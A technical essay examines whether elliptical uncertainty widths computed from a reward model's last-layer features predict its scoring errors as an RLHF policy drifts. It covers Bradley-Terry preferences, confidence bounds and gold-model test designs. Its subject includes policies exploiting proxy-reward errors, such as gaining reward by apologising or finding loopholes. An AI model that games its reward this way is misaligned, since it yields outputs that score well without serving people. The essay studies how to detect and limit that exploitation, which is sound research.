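# Do last-layer elliptical widths predict reward model errors as the policy drifts?

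## Reward models, policy drift and the elliptical width

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on human judgements and then use it in place of human judges, because reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people could supply. Its scores are most trustworthy on responses that resemble its training data, and optimisation moves the language model away from such responses. The elliptical width estimates how uncertain the reward model's score is for a given response. Computing it requires only the numbers that the reward model produces just before its last layer, for that response and for the training data. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) took the formula from research on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly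 chooses among options of uncertain value. They proposed it as a substitute for training several reward models and comparing their scores, which takes more compute. The NeurIPS version is titled *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The user prefers the second answer. Such comparisons are popular because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

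The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons, links such choices to scores. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response y_c to the rejected response y_r is

P(y_c preferred to y_r) = exp(r(x, y_c)) / [exp(r(x, y_c)) + exp(r(x, y_r))] = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the observed choices are as probable as possible under this formula. Only differences between rewards enter it, so adding five points to every score would change nothing, and the preference data cannot fix the zero point of the scale.

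To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put a single linear layer in its place. For each prompt and response the network computes a vector e(x, y) of d numbers, the last-layer features, and the linear layer turns them into a score:

r(x, y) = φᵀe(x, y).

Here φ is a vector of d weights, and the score is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. Liu and colleagues list d as 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter one. With the features fixed, fitting φ is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two feature vectors in each pair. In practice, training usually changes the features too.

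The reward model's features come largely from pretraining on enormous amounts of text and serve many tasks, but its weights φ come from the preference data alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for the source of errors on unfamiliar responses in the weights.

### Policy drift and overoptimization

The language model under training is called the policy. The usual objective is to maximise the average reward of its responses, minus a penalty of β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and its starting version. The KL divergence measures how differently two models spread probability over possible responses. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) optimise this objective in many small updates. Best-of-n sampling also selects for high reward, but without any training, by drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

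Only the penalty in the objective favours responses like those in the preference data. Whatever raises the score becomes more frequent, and small changes add up over hundreds of updates. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a distribution shift, because the reward model learns from the starting policy's responses and then scores a policy that keeps moving away from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the policy may find things that were rare in the data, such as styles, lengths, formats and loopholes, where the reward model has to extrapolate. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies, so a policy could gain reward simply by apologising.

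The proxy reward is the score from the learned reward model that the policy is trained to maximise. The gold reward is the score treated as the truth in a test, usually from a larger reward model that also labelled the proxy's training pairs. The reward error is the gap between the two on one response, and the signed error is proxy minus gold, so a positive value means an overestimate. Because each scale has an arbitrary zero point, the subtraction is meaningful only after the scales are aligned. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted every reward model so that the initial policy scored zero on average.

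Overoptimization is the stage at which proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward first rose and then declined, following d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning and d(α − βd) under best-of-n sampling. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and α and β are fitted constants. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Proxy reward kept rising over the same range.

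Part of the gap is a selection effect. Suppose that proxy reward equals gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy reward then selects for both gold reward and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward raises gold reward by half a point on average. Under this model, gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but never falls. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, and concluded that either the noise must violate these assumptions or another effect was also present. Extrapolation beyond the preference data is an obvious candidate for that other effect, and it is the one that the elliptical width could detect.

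In the same experiments, the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence without any measurable gain in gold reward, and its effect on gold reward resembled early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. They also note that a policy can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. KL divergence measures how far the whole policy has moved, but it does not identify the responses that fall where the reward model had little training data.

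### Missing data and noisy labels

A score can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the right model, and more training data would reduce it (*Machine Learning*, 2025). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction.

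Preference labels have plenty of the aleatoric kind. When two answers are equally good, the label is a coin toss, and a million further comparisons would not make the next toss predictable. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that about 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue, are noisy. For a label Y, a pair X and model parameters θ, *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, splits the total variance as

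Var[Y | X] = Var_θ(E[Y | X, θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | X, θ]).

The first term on the right is epistemic. It is large when parameter values that fit the data about equally well give different predictions. The remaining term is the average coin-toss variance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only the judge's choice is random. The underlying reward is a fixed number, so uncertainty about it is purely epistemic.

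The elliptical width is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. Its formula uses the features but not the labels, so two datasets with identical features would give identical widths even if judges disagreed much more in one than in the other. Label noise affects the confidence radius, which is multiplied by the width to bound the reward error. The width covers only epistemic uncertainty about the weights φ. It takes the features as given, so it can't show whether they omit something people care about, however well the data cover the feature space.

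### The design matrix and the width

The design matrix summarises which directions in feature space the preference data covered:

M_D = λI + Σ e(x, y)e(x, y)ᵀ.

The sum runs over both responses in every preference pair. Each term is an outer product, a d-by-d matrix of the products of every pair of features. I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. Adding λI guarantees that M_D has an inverse even if the training features have no component along some direction. For any direction v of length one, vᵀM_Dv equals λ plus the sum of the squared components of the training features along v. A large value means that many responses have features with a component along v, or that a few have large ones.

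The elliptical width of a response with features e is

U(x, y) = √(eᵀM_D⁻¹e).

The symmetric matrix M_D has d perpendicular axes, each with its own amount of coverage. Inverting M_D replaces each coverage with its reciprocal, so the squared width is the sum of e's squared components along these axes, each divided by the coverage of its axis. Components along well-covered axes add almost nothing to the sum, so those along poorly covered axes dominate it. Responses of equal width lie on an ellipse around the origin (an ellipsoid in higher dimensions), which is long in directions where the data was plentiful and short where it was scarce.

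With two features and M_D = diag(100, 4), the response (1, 0) has width √(1/100) = 0.1. The response (0, 1) has the same length but width √(1/4) = 0.5, five times as much, because the data covered its direction 25 times less. Width also scales with length, so (5, 0) has width 0.5 too, although it points entirely in the well-covered direction.

The preference data can cover a combination of features poorly even when it covers each feature well. Suppose one feature tracks length and the other politeness, and the two nearly always rise and fall together in the data. A matrix with 52 in both diagonal entries and 48 in both off-diagonal entries describes such a case. Its axes are "both features up" (coverage 100) and "one up, the other down" (coverage 4). A response whose feature vector has norm one has width 0.1 if it lies along the first axis and 0.5 if it lies along the second. A long, rude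 response would therefore get a large width even though the data contains many long responses and many rude ones.

Zhang and colleagues build M_D from the features of single responses, as above. *RewardUQ* has a width of the same form, √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is the feature vector, but builds H from the difference between the chosen and rejected features in each pair. This follows the Bradley-Terry model more closely. If a feature has the same value for both responses in every pair, for instance because it depends only on the prompt, it cancels out of the comparison and the labels carry no information about its weight. The feature still adds coverage to M_D but not to H. The exact derivation would also give more weight to pairs whose outcome is hard for the model to predict, but *RewardUQ* omits this weighting to save computation.

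### Relation to the Mahalanobis distance

Zhang and colleagues describe the width as a Mahalanobis distance in feature space, which is close but not exact. The classical Mahalanobis distance of a point e from a set of data is √((e − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(e − μ)), where μ is the mean of the data and S is its covariance matrix. It measures how unusual the point is, in standard deviations. The elliptical width is measured from the origin instead of the mean, and it uses a sum of products of the preference-data features instead of a covariance matrix.

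The example above can show the difference. Suppose 100 training responses have a first feature with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, and an uncorrelated second feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. If λ is small enough to ignore, their design matrix is again diag(100, 4).

| Features of the response | Elliptical width | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 5.2 |
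| (0.8, 0), the mean of the data | 0.08 | 0 |
| (0, 0), the origin | 0 | 1.33 |

Both measures single out (0, 1), but they disagree on the last two rows because the layer is linear. If the weights φ are off by some vector Δ, the score is off by Δᵀe. This error is zero at the origin for any Δ, so wrong weights cannot produce a wrong score there, however unusual the response is, but they can at the mean of the data.

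Ten times as many preference pairs from the same source would shrink the widths by a factor of about three (the square root of ten) but leave Mahalanobis distances roughly unchanged. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulates. In linear regression, the squared width without the λ term is the leverage of a data point.

### Cost

The reward model already computes e(x, y) to produce a score. Computing M_D takes one pass over the preference data, and the matrix is inverted once, before policy training starts. Each width then takes on the order of d² operations. With 4,096 features, that is about 17 million multiplications, while a model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion to process a single token (a word or piece of a word). The stored inverse has 17 million entries, whereas an ensemble of reward models keeps several networks in memory, each with billions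 of parameters, and runs all of them on every response. The saving in computation and memory holds only while the reward model stays fixed, because retraining it changes the features and the matrix has to be built again.

### The question

A cheap number is useful only if it tracks the errors that matter. For a response that the policy produces during training, let U be its elliptical width and E the absolute difference between its proxy and gold reward, on aligned scales. The question has a version for single responses and one for whole training runs:

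- Response by response: among responses from the same stage of training, do those with larger U tend to have larger E?
- Over the course of training: as the policy drifts and the average E grows, does the average U grow with it?

Widths could predict how errors grow over training without predicting which responses have larger errors at any given stage, because drift could raise all widths and errors together. The widths could then still help a developer decide when to stop training, but there would be no basis for penalising individual responses according to their width.

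## What the theory says about width and error

The theoretical case for the elliptical width U is an upper bound on reward error. With high probability, the error on a response is at most the confidence radius b times U. The fitted weights φ̂ probably lie close to the correct weights φ*, except in directions that the data covered poorly. A response can therefore have a large error only if its features have a large component in such a direction. Zhang and colleagues needed further assumptions and an added constant to extend the argument from bandits to reward models.

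### From weights to scores

Suppose for now that the gold reward is exactly linear in the last-layer features, so that it equals φ*ᵀe(x, y), and that training leaves the features alone. If Δ = φ̂ − φ*, the signed error on a response with features e is Δᵀe. Suppose also that Δ lies in the confidence region

√(ΔᵀMΔ) ≤ b,

where M is a coverage matrix such as M_D. The region is an ellipsoid, narrow in well-covered directions and long in poorly covered ones. With M = diag(100, 4) and b = 1, the first weight can be off by at most 0.1 and the second by at most 0.5.

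The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the inner product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. Applied to M^(1/2)Δ and M^(−1/2)e, it gives

|Δᵀe| = |(M^(1/2)Δ)ᵀ(M^(−1/2)e)| ≤ √(ΔᵀMΔ) · √(eᵀM⁻¹e) ≤ b·U.

For any e, some Δ in the region (a multiple of M⁻¹e) produces an error of exactly b·U. The width is therefore proportional to the worst error that any plausible set of weights could cause on that response. But a reward model has only one set of weights, and on most responses its error will be well below the worst case.

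### The size of the confidence region

Li, Lu and Zhou (2017), in *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*, derived such a region for problems with outcomes such as clicks. The expected outcome for an option with features X is μ(Xᵀφ*), where μ is a fixed increasing function. In logistic regression, μ is the function σ from the Bradley-Terry model. Their coverage matrix is V = ΣXXᵀ, and the derivation has three steps:

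1. The fitted weights solve Σ(Y_i − μ(X_iᵀφ̂))X_i = 0, where Y_i is the i-th label. Rearranging gives Σ[μ(X_iᵀφ̂) − μ(X_iᵀφ*)]X_i = Σε_iX_i, where ε_i is the random part of the label.
2. By the mean value theorem, the left-hand side equals FΔ, where F is the sum of the terms XXᵀ, each multiplied by a slope of μ. If no slope is below κ, then √(ΔᵀVΔ) is at most 1/κ times the size of the noise sum Σε_iX_i, measured with V⁻¹.
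3. For independent labels, that size is at most 4τ√(d + log(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Here τ describes the scale of the noise and is 1/2 for yes-or-no labels.

Together these steps give b = (4τ/κ)√(d + log(1/δ)). The slope of the logistic function is never above 1/4, so for 4,096 features and δ = 0.05 the radius b is at least 512. The squared widths of the training inputs add up to d, so with 100,000 labels a typical width is √(4,096/100,000), or about 0.2. The bound then allows an error of about 100 reward points. A two-point lead already corresponds to an 88% preference, so this bound rules out almost nothing.

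Typical errors are much smaller. In large samples, φ̂ is approximately normally distributed around φ*, with covariance equal to the inverse of ΣμʹXXᵀ, where μʹ is the slope. If all slopes are 1/4, the error on a given input has mean zero and standard deviation 2U, which is 0.4 points in the example instead of 100. Much of the difference comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz step, which has to cover every direction at once, including the worst. Li and colleagues point out that this makes the bound larger by a factor of √d, which is 64 here.

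Their sharper theorem avoids that factor. It bounds the error in a given direction by (3τ/κ)√log(1/δ) · U, or about 10U in the example. But even with the most favourable slope, the proof requires the smallest eigenvalue of V to be at least 2,048d². If no feature vector is longer than 1, that takes at least 2,048d³ labels, or about 140 trillion for 4,096 features. Anthropic's HH dataset has about 170,000 preference pairs. The normal approximation may well be good with far fewer labels than the proof requires, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

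The sharper bound also assumes that the direction is chosen independently of the label noise. Policy training violates this assumption because it searches for responses that score highly under φ̂, which are disproportionately those whose reward φ̂ overestimates. Only the looser bound can be relied on for such responses. Under strong optimisation, a policy could in principle find responses with errors up to √d times larger than the typical error at the same width.

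### Preference labels and feature differences

For a preference pair, let q = e(x, y_c) − e(x, y_r) be the difference between the two feature vectors. Under the Bradley-Terry model the probability of the label is σ(φ*ᵀq), so q takes the place of X in the derivation. The curvature of the loss, meaning its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights, is

Σ p(1 − p)qqᵀ,

where p is the predicted probability of the observed choice. This curvature determines how precisely the labels fix each weight, and it contains only differences within pairs.

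Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved the corresponding bound. Written with sums instead of averages, their coverage matrix is H = λI + Σqqᵀ and their confidence region is

√(ΔᵀHΔ) ≤ C√((d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB²).

C is an unspecified constant, B is an upper bound on the length of φ*, and L is an upper bound on the length of the feature vectors. The term λB² accounts for directions without any data, where only the bound on the length of the weights restricts Δ. The slope γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)) has the same role as κ. Its reciprocal is about 5 when LB = 1, 150 when LB = 5 and 22,000 when LB = 10. A large LB allows rewards to be far apart. When they are, judges agree on almost every comparison, so their labels give little information about the exact size of the gap.

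Zhang and colleagues use M_D, which sums over single responses. Their proof applies step 2 from Li and colleagues to a loss on pairs, but in Li and colleagues' setting each label belongs to one feature vector. For pairs, the left-hand side of step 1 becomes a sum of multiples of q, so the resulting bound is in terms of Σqqᵀ instead of M_D.

A small dataset shows how far the two matrices can diverge. Let the first feature be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let the second feature, ℓ, describe something that both responses in a pair share, such as their format. There are 1,000 pairs of the form (1, ℓ) and (0, ℓ), with ℓ = 1 in half of them and ℓ = −1 in the other half, and λ = 1. Then

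M_D = diag(1001, 2001) and H = diag(1001, 1).

The difference within every pair is (1, 0), so the labels contain no information about the second weight.

| Response | Width from M_D | Width from H |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| (0, 3) | 0.067 | 3 |

Suppose the correct second weight is −1 and training leaves the fitted one at 0. If the policy then produces the response (0, 3), its gold reward is −3 and its proxy reward is 0, an error of 3 points. The width from M_D covers this error only if b is at least 45. With 100,000 such pairs, that width would fall to 0.0067 and make the estimate look more certain, but the error would stay at 3 because these data cannot reduce it.

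With the same λ, the width from H is at least 0.71 times the width from M_D, because H is at most 2M_D in every direction. The width from H can also be larger than the width from M_D by any factor. Using single responses can therefore greatly understate uncertainty, but can overstate it by at most about 41%.

The hidden uncertainty is harmless if the shared feature depends only on the prompt, because a wrong weight on it shifts the scores of all responses to that prompt equally and leaves their order unchanged. The width from H may then be needlessly large. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Under the difference matrix, the width of (1, 1) grows without limit as λ approaches zero. Subtracting (1, 0) as a reference vector leaves (0, 1), whose width is at most 1. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.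 In policy training, another response to the same prompt would be a natural choice. Zhang and colleagues subtract the features of reference responses in their training method, but they still measure the result with M_D.

The uncertainty does matter when the policy can change something that both responses in each training pair had in common. For example, if the same model wrote both responses, they may share habits of style that the policy later abandons. We can then learn little from the labels about how much those habits are worth.

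### Networks that learn their features

The bounds above all assume fixed features. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) analyses a bandit algorithm that learns its features with a neural network and computes elliptical widths from the last hidden layer. Its theory concerns networks with very many units per layer, where each hidden weight needs to change only slightly to fit the data.

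They write the true reward of an input x as

r(x) = φ*ᵀe(x) + φ₀ᵀg(x)(w* − w₀).

Here φ₀ and w₀ are the initial weights of the last layer and the hidden layers, g(x) is the initial gradient of the features with respect to the hidden weights, and w* is a set of hidden weights close to w₀. The second term corrects for the part of the reward that is not linear in the features.

The formula might suggest that the reward is nearly linear, but it holds for any choice of φ*. In the proof, Xu and colleagues choose w* so that the correction equals whatever the linear part misses. A sufficiently wide network always makes this possible. How good the linear approximation is depends on the size of the correction, which they bound for a single input by a constant times

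d√(log(1/δ) · (r − r̃)ᵀK⁻¹(r − r̃)).

The vector r holds the true rewards, and r̃ holds the network's outputs. K is the neural tangent kernel matrix. Each entry measures how similarly a small change in the network's weights affects its outputs on two inputs. The bound grows with d and does not shrink as the network gets wider.

In their main theorem, the correction's contribution to regret does shrink, as the network's width to the power −1/6. Regret is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option, so it depends on differences between options. Xu and colleagues assume that the gradients g for any two inputs differ by a limited amount, so the corrections nearly cancel. This is hard to reconcile with their other assumption, that K is positive definite, which forces the gradients of distinct inputs to differ by an amount that grows with the square root of the network's width.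 Even if the two assumptions were compatible, the correction would not cancel in a bound on the error of a single response, because that bound involves no second option.

### The theorem for reward models

Zhang and colleagues combine these ingredients. For an infinitely wide reward model with a positive definite neural tangent kernel, trained on Bradley-Terry preferences, their Theorem 3.1 states that with probability 1 − δ

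|gold reward − proxy reward| ≤ b√(eᵀM_D⁻¹e) + const.

The constant is an upper bound on the correction term. It is dropped when responses are compared, on the grounds that it is the same for all of them. But the correction itself varies between responses. It might add a full point to the error on one response and nothing on another, and the width would not reflect the difference. More preference data shrinks b·U relative to the correction, so an increasing share of the remaining error can come from the correction, which the width leaves out. The correction need not be small in the setup with a simulated gold reward, because the gold reward there comes from a 13-billion-parameter model with its own features, while the proxy has 7 billion parameters.

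The correction also affects the weights. If the gold reward has a nonlinear part, the preference labels reflect it, and fitting a linear function to them pulls φ̂ away from φ*. Xu and colleagues include a bias term for this in their confidence region. Zhang and colleagues take their region from Li and colleagues, whose model has no such term. Their proof therefore has two gaps, the missing bias term and the use of M_D for paired data. Adding a bias term would address the first but weaken the bound, and replacing M_D with the difference matrix would close the second.

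Networks used in practice are far from the infinite width that the theory assumes. Xu and colleagues' finite-width version requires, among other conditions, that the number of units per layer exceed the 18th power of the number of rounds between network updates. They updated every 100 rounds in their experiments, which would require more than 10³⁶ units per layer, and their network had 2,000. Their theory also starts from random weights, whereas a reward model starts from a pretrained language model. Zhang and colleagues support the infinite-width assumption by citing earlier work that successfully used neural tangent kernels to study the fine-tuning of language models. That work is some evidence that fine-tuning can resemble the idealised case, but it does not measure how far a particular reward model's features move. Features that move are fitted to the same labels as the final weights,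 so they absorb some of the noise in those labels. The confidence region leaves out that noise because it treats the features as given.

The formula of Xu and colleagues also applies only to a finite list of inputs, which contains every option the learner will ever face. For a reward model, that would be every response the policy might produce. Their bound on the correction can only increase as the list grows, so policy drift can make the "constant" larger.

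The theory also requires the labels to follow the Bradley-Terry model. Zhang and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 30% of the pairs in their simulated experiments. A response that leads by five points in gold score then wins only about 70% of its comparisons, as if it led by 0.8 points. More data of the same kind would not correct this shrinking of the lead, and the width does not reflect it.

Finally, b is a tuning parameter in practice. Zhang and colleagues tried values of 1, 5, 10 and 15 for b², and chose the one that kept uncertainty stable late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts. The largest value makes b about 3.9, whereas the proof by Li and colleagues gives 512 for 4,096 features. Tuning is reasonable because a radius of 512 would make b·U outweigh every reward, but b·U is then no longer a confidence interval with a known probability, which leaves only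 the claim that a larger width goes with a larger error.

### Why the bound does not imply a correlation

Even a correct proof of the bound would not establish that claim. If M = diag(100, 4) and b = 1, as before, and the fitted weights are off by Δ = (0.1, 0), then Δ lies on the edge of the confidence region. The response (1, 0) has width 0.1 and error 0.1, while (0, 1) has width 0.5 and error 0. The bound holds for every response, yet the response with the larger width has the smaller error.

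Bandit algorithms work even if width doesn't correlate with error. The algorithm of Li and colleagues adds a multiple of the width to each option's estimated reward and picks the option with the highest total. If the width overstates the uncertainty, the learner tries the option, observes its reward, and adds its features to V, which reduces the width. The proof that the learner loses little reward requires only that the bound holds and that the widths of the chosen options shrink quickly enough. Policy training with a fixed reward model adds no new labels, so a width that is too large keeps penalising a good response, and one that is too small leaves an overrated response without a penalty.

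A valid lower bound on the reward can still be useful because it steers the policy away from responses that the data hardly covered. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however large the number of comparisons n. If the policy maximises a lower bound instead, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This result does not show whether the poorly covered responses have larger errors than others.

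### The correlation to expect if the theory holds

Normally distributed weights do imply a correlation, and its size is easy to calculate. Suppose the features are fixed, the gold reward is linear in them, and U comes from the correct matrix. The error on a response is then approximately

error = s · U · z,

where s is a constant and z is a standard normal variable, independent of U. If most pairs are close calls, s is about 2. The width sets the scale of the error, while z determines its sign and how large it is relative to that scale.

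The signed error has no correlation with the width in this model, because overestimates and underestimates are equally likely at every width. For the absolute error, let c be the standard deviation of the widths divided by their mean. Pearson correlations do not depend on units, so the mean width can be set to 1. The average of |z| is √(2/π) = 0.798, and therefore

- the covariance of |error| and U is 0.798sc²;
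- the variance of |error| is s²(1 + c²) − (0.798s)² = s²(0.363 + c²);
- the correlation is 0.798c / √(0.363 + c²).

The correlation thus depends only on how much the widths vary. If all responses have nearly the same width, almost all of the variation in error comes from z. However much the widths vary, the correlation never exceeds 0.80.

Policy optimisation can change these numbers because it favours responses with positive errors. The last column of the table shows the correlation when z has a mean of 2 instead of 0.

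| Spread of widths (c) | Correlation, z with mean 0 | Correlation, z with mean 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Upper limit | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A correlation of about 0.5 between width and absolute error on single responses would therefore not be evidence against the theory. A perfect width would achieve this correlation if c = 0.5 and the errors were unbiased, and it would account for about a quarter of the variance in absolute error. An experimenter needs to know c to judge whether an observed correlation is low.

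The limit of 0.80 assumes that z varies independently across responses. All responses share the same weight error Δ, so independence is plausible only if their features point in many different directions. If the policy moves along a single direction in feature space, z is constant, so the absolute error is proportional to the width and their correlation is 1.

Averaging over responses also raises the correlation. If each point in a plot is the average of 100 responses with equal widths, and widths differ between points with c = 0.5, the random variation in |z| mostly averages out and the correlation rises from 0.51 to 0.99. Zhang and colleagues report correlations of 0.984 and 0.994 from plots of uncertainty against the reward gap during policy training. Values that high are compatible with a correlation of only about 0.5 among individual responses.

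## How to test whether widths predict errors

Measuring a reward model's error requires a gold reward to compare against, and human preference labels do not provide one. Most tests therefore use a second reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judges.

### The simulation with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues introduced this design, which has five steps:

1. They chose a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold model.
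2. The initial policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts. The gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring response became the preferred one. This produced 100,000 labelled pairs, of which 10% served as a validation set.
3. On the remaining pairs they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling.
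5. The gold model scored the resulting responses. It had no influence on the optimisation.

Testing an uncertainty estimate also requires computing the width of each response from the proxy's features and comparing it with the gap between the two scores. Zhang and colleagues did this for responses they logged every 10 PPO steps.

In step 2 the better response always wins, however small its lead, but human annotators typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) therefore added a condition with 25% of the pairs mislabelled. It used open models, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model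 and drew each label at random with its Bradley-Terry probability, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

The kind of label noise affects what a test of the width measures. Random mislabelling flips the labels of obvious pairs as often as close ones, whereas Bradley-Terry sampling puts most of the wrong labels on close pairs, as the theory behind the width assumes. The theory derives the error in the weights from randomness in the labels, so a test without noise mostly measures errors with other causes, such as a gold reward that is not linear in the proxy's features.

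### Measuring drift

The number of training steps is the simplest measure of drift, but KL divergence from the initial policy is better for comparing runs. A step moves the policy further at a high learning rate than at a low one, so step 500 of one run may not be comparable with step 500 of another. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

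For best-of-n sampling, the usual formula for the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. It gives 4.5 nats for n = 256, 8.4 for n = 12,500 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula is an upper bound and is not always exact. For example, if a policy only ever gives two equally likely responses to a prompt, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

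Proxy reward is a better basis than KL divergence for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for both optimisation and overoptimisation, but the two methods looked more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward. The KL ranges also differ widely in Coste and colleagues' experiments, where best-of-n stopped at 8.4 nats and the plots of PPO runs extend to about 150.

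Best-of-n is also a weaker test of the width than PPO, because all its responses come from the initial policy. PPO can arrive at responses that the initial policy would almost never write, and those are where a developer most needs a warning. But best-of-n is easier to study. Aouad and colleagues generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts, about a million in total. With such a pool, an experimenter can compute every width and error once and then simulate any n up to 8,192.

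### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model stands in for the labels people give, which may differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues point out that labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to match their intent, and that the gold-model simulation does not capture the resulting overoptimization.

The gold model can also share the proxy's mistakes, since both are language models with similar pretraining. If both overrate confident but false answers, the gap between their scores is small and the test counts a small width as correct. The gold model's training data is limited too, so as the policy drifts away from the proxy's data, it may also leave the gold model's. The gold scores may therefore be least reliable when the test matters most.

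Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, averaged two gold models from different model families to reduce the dependence on one model. Their scores had a correlation of 0.925 on reference responses. The researchers also checked the gold reward against language models from another family, which agreed with it on about 86% of 444 pairs of responses.

No fixed score can represent every pattern of preferences. A majority of judges may prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, but no three numbers have that order. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no Bradley-Terry reward reproduces the preferences exactly, the best-fitting one depends on which responses people compared. With real judges, the reward a proxy should learn could therefore change as the policy drifts, whereas in the simulation it stays the same.

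### Which error to predict

Zhang and colleagues compared uncertainty with the absolute difference between gold and proxy reward. This fits the theory, which bounds the error in both directions, but only overestimates lead the policy to favour a response more than it should. If the proxy overrates one response by two points and underrates another by two, both have an absolute error of 2, but training makes the first more common and the second rarer. Widths that are large mainly for underrated responses could still correlate with absolute error, and penalising them would push the policy further away from good answers.

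Wang and colleagues instead use the signed error, which they call rent. Under the theory in the previous section, however, the signed error does not correlate with the width until the policy starts to select for overestimates. The size of the overestimate, which is the signed error if positive and zero otherwise, is a useful compromise. Reporting it next to the absolute error would show whether the width identifies the errors that a policy can exploit.

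A test of whether widths predict a fall in gold reward would miss some reward model errors. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the proxy's errors grew considerably while gold reward levelled off instead of falling. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward.

Low gold reward is a poor measure of reward error, because a bad response that the proxy correctly scores as bad has no reward error. The result also depends on which responses are tested. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of −0.05 between ensemble disagreement and gold reward on ordinary responses, but −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to exploit the proxy.

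### Aligning the two scales

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that preference labels compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the proxy's scores for each prompt doesn't change its training loss. Gao and colleagues shift all of a reward model's scores by the same amount, which removes only the average of these constants.

The remaining offsets can distort even a comparison within one prompt. Suppose three responses to a prompt have signed errors of −1, 0 and 2. If the proxy adds one point to all three scores, the errors become 0, 1 and 3. The proxy still ranks the responses as before, but the first response, rather than the second, now has the smallest absolute error.

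One remedy is to collect several responses to each prompt from the initial policy and subtract their mean score, separately for the proxy and the gold model. The error then measures how far the proxy overstates the improvement over the initial policy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this kind of centring in *Poolwise* as a way to select training data from many prompts. Centring lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, because the prompt means contained information about quality. That loss is irrelevant here because the policy only chooses between responses to the same prompt.

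The width has to match the centred error, so it should be the width of e − ē, where ē is the mean feature vector of the reference responses to the prompt.

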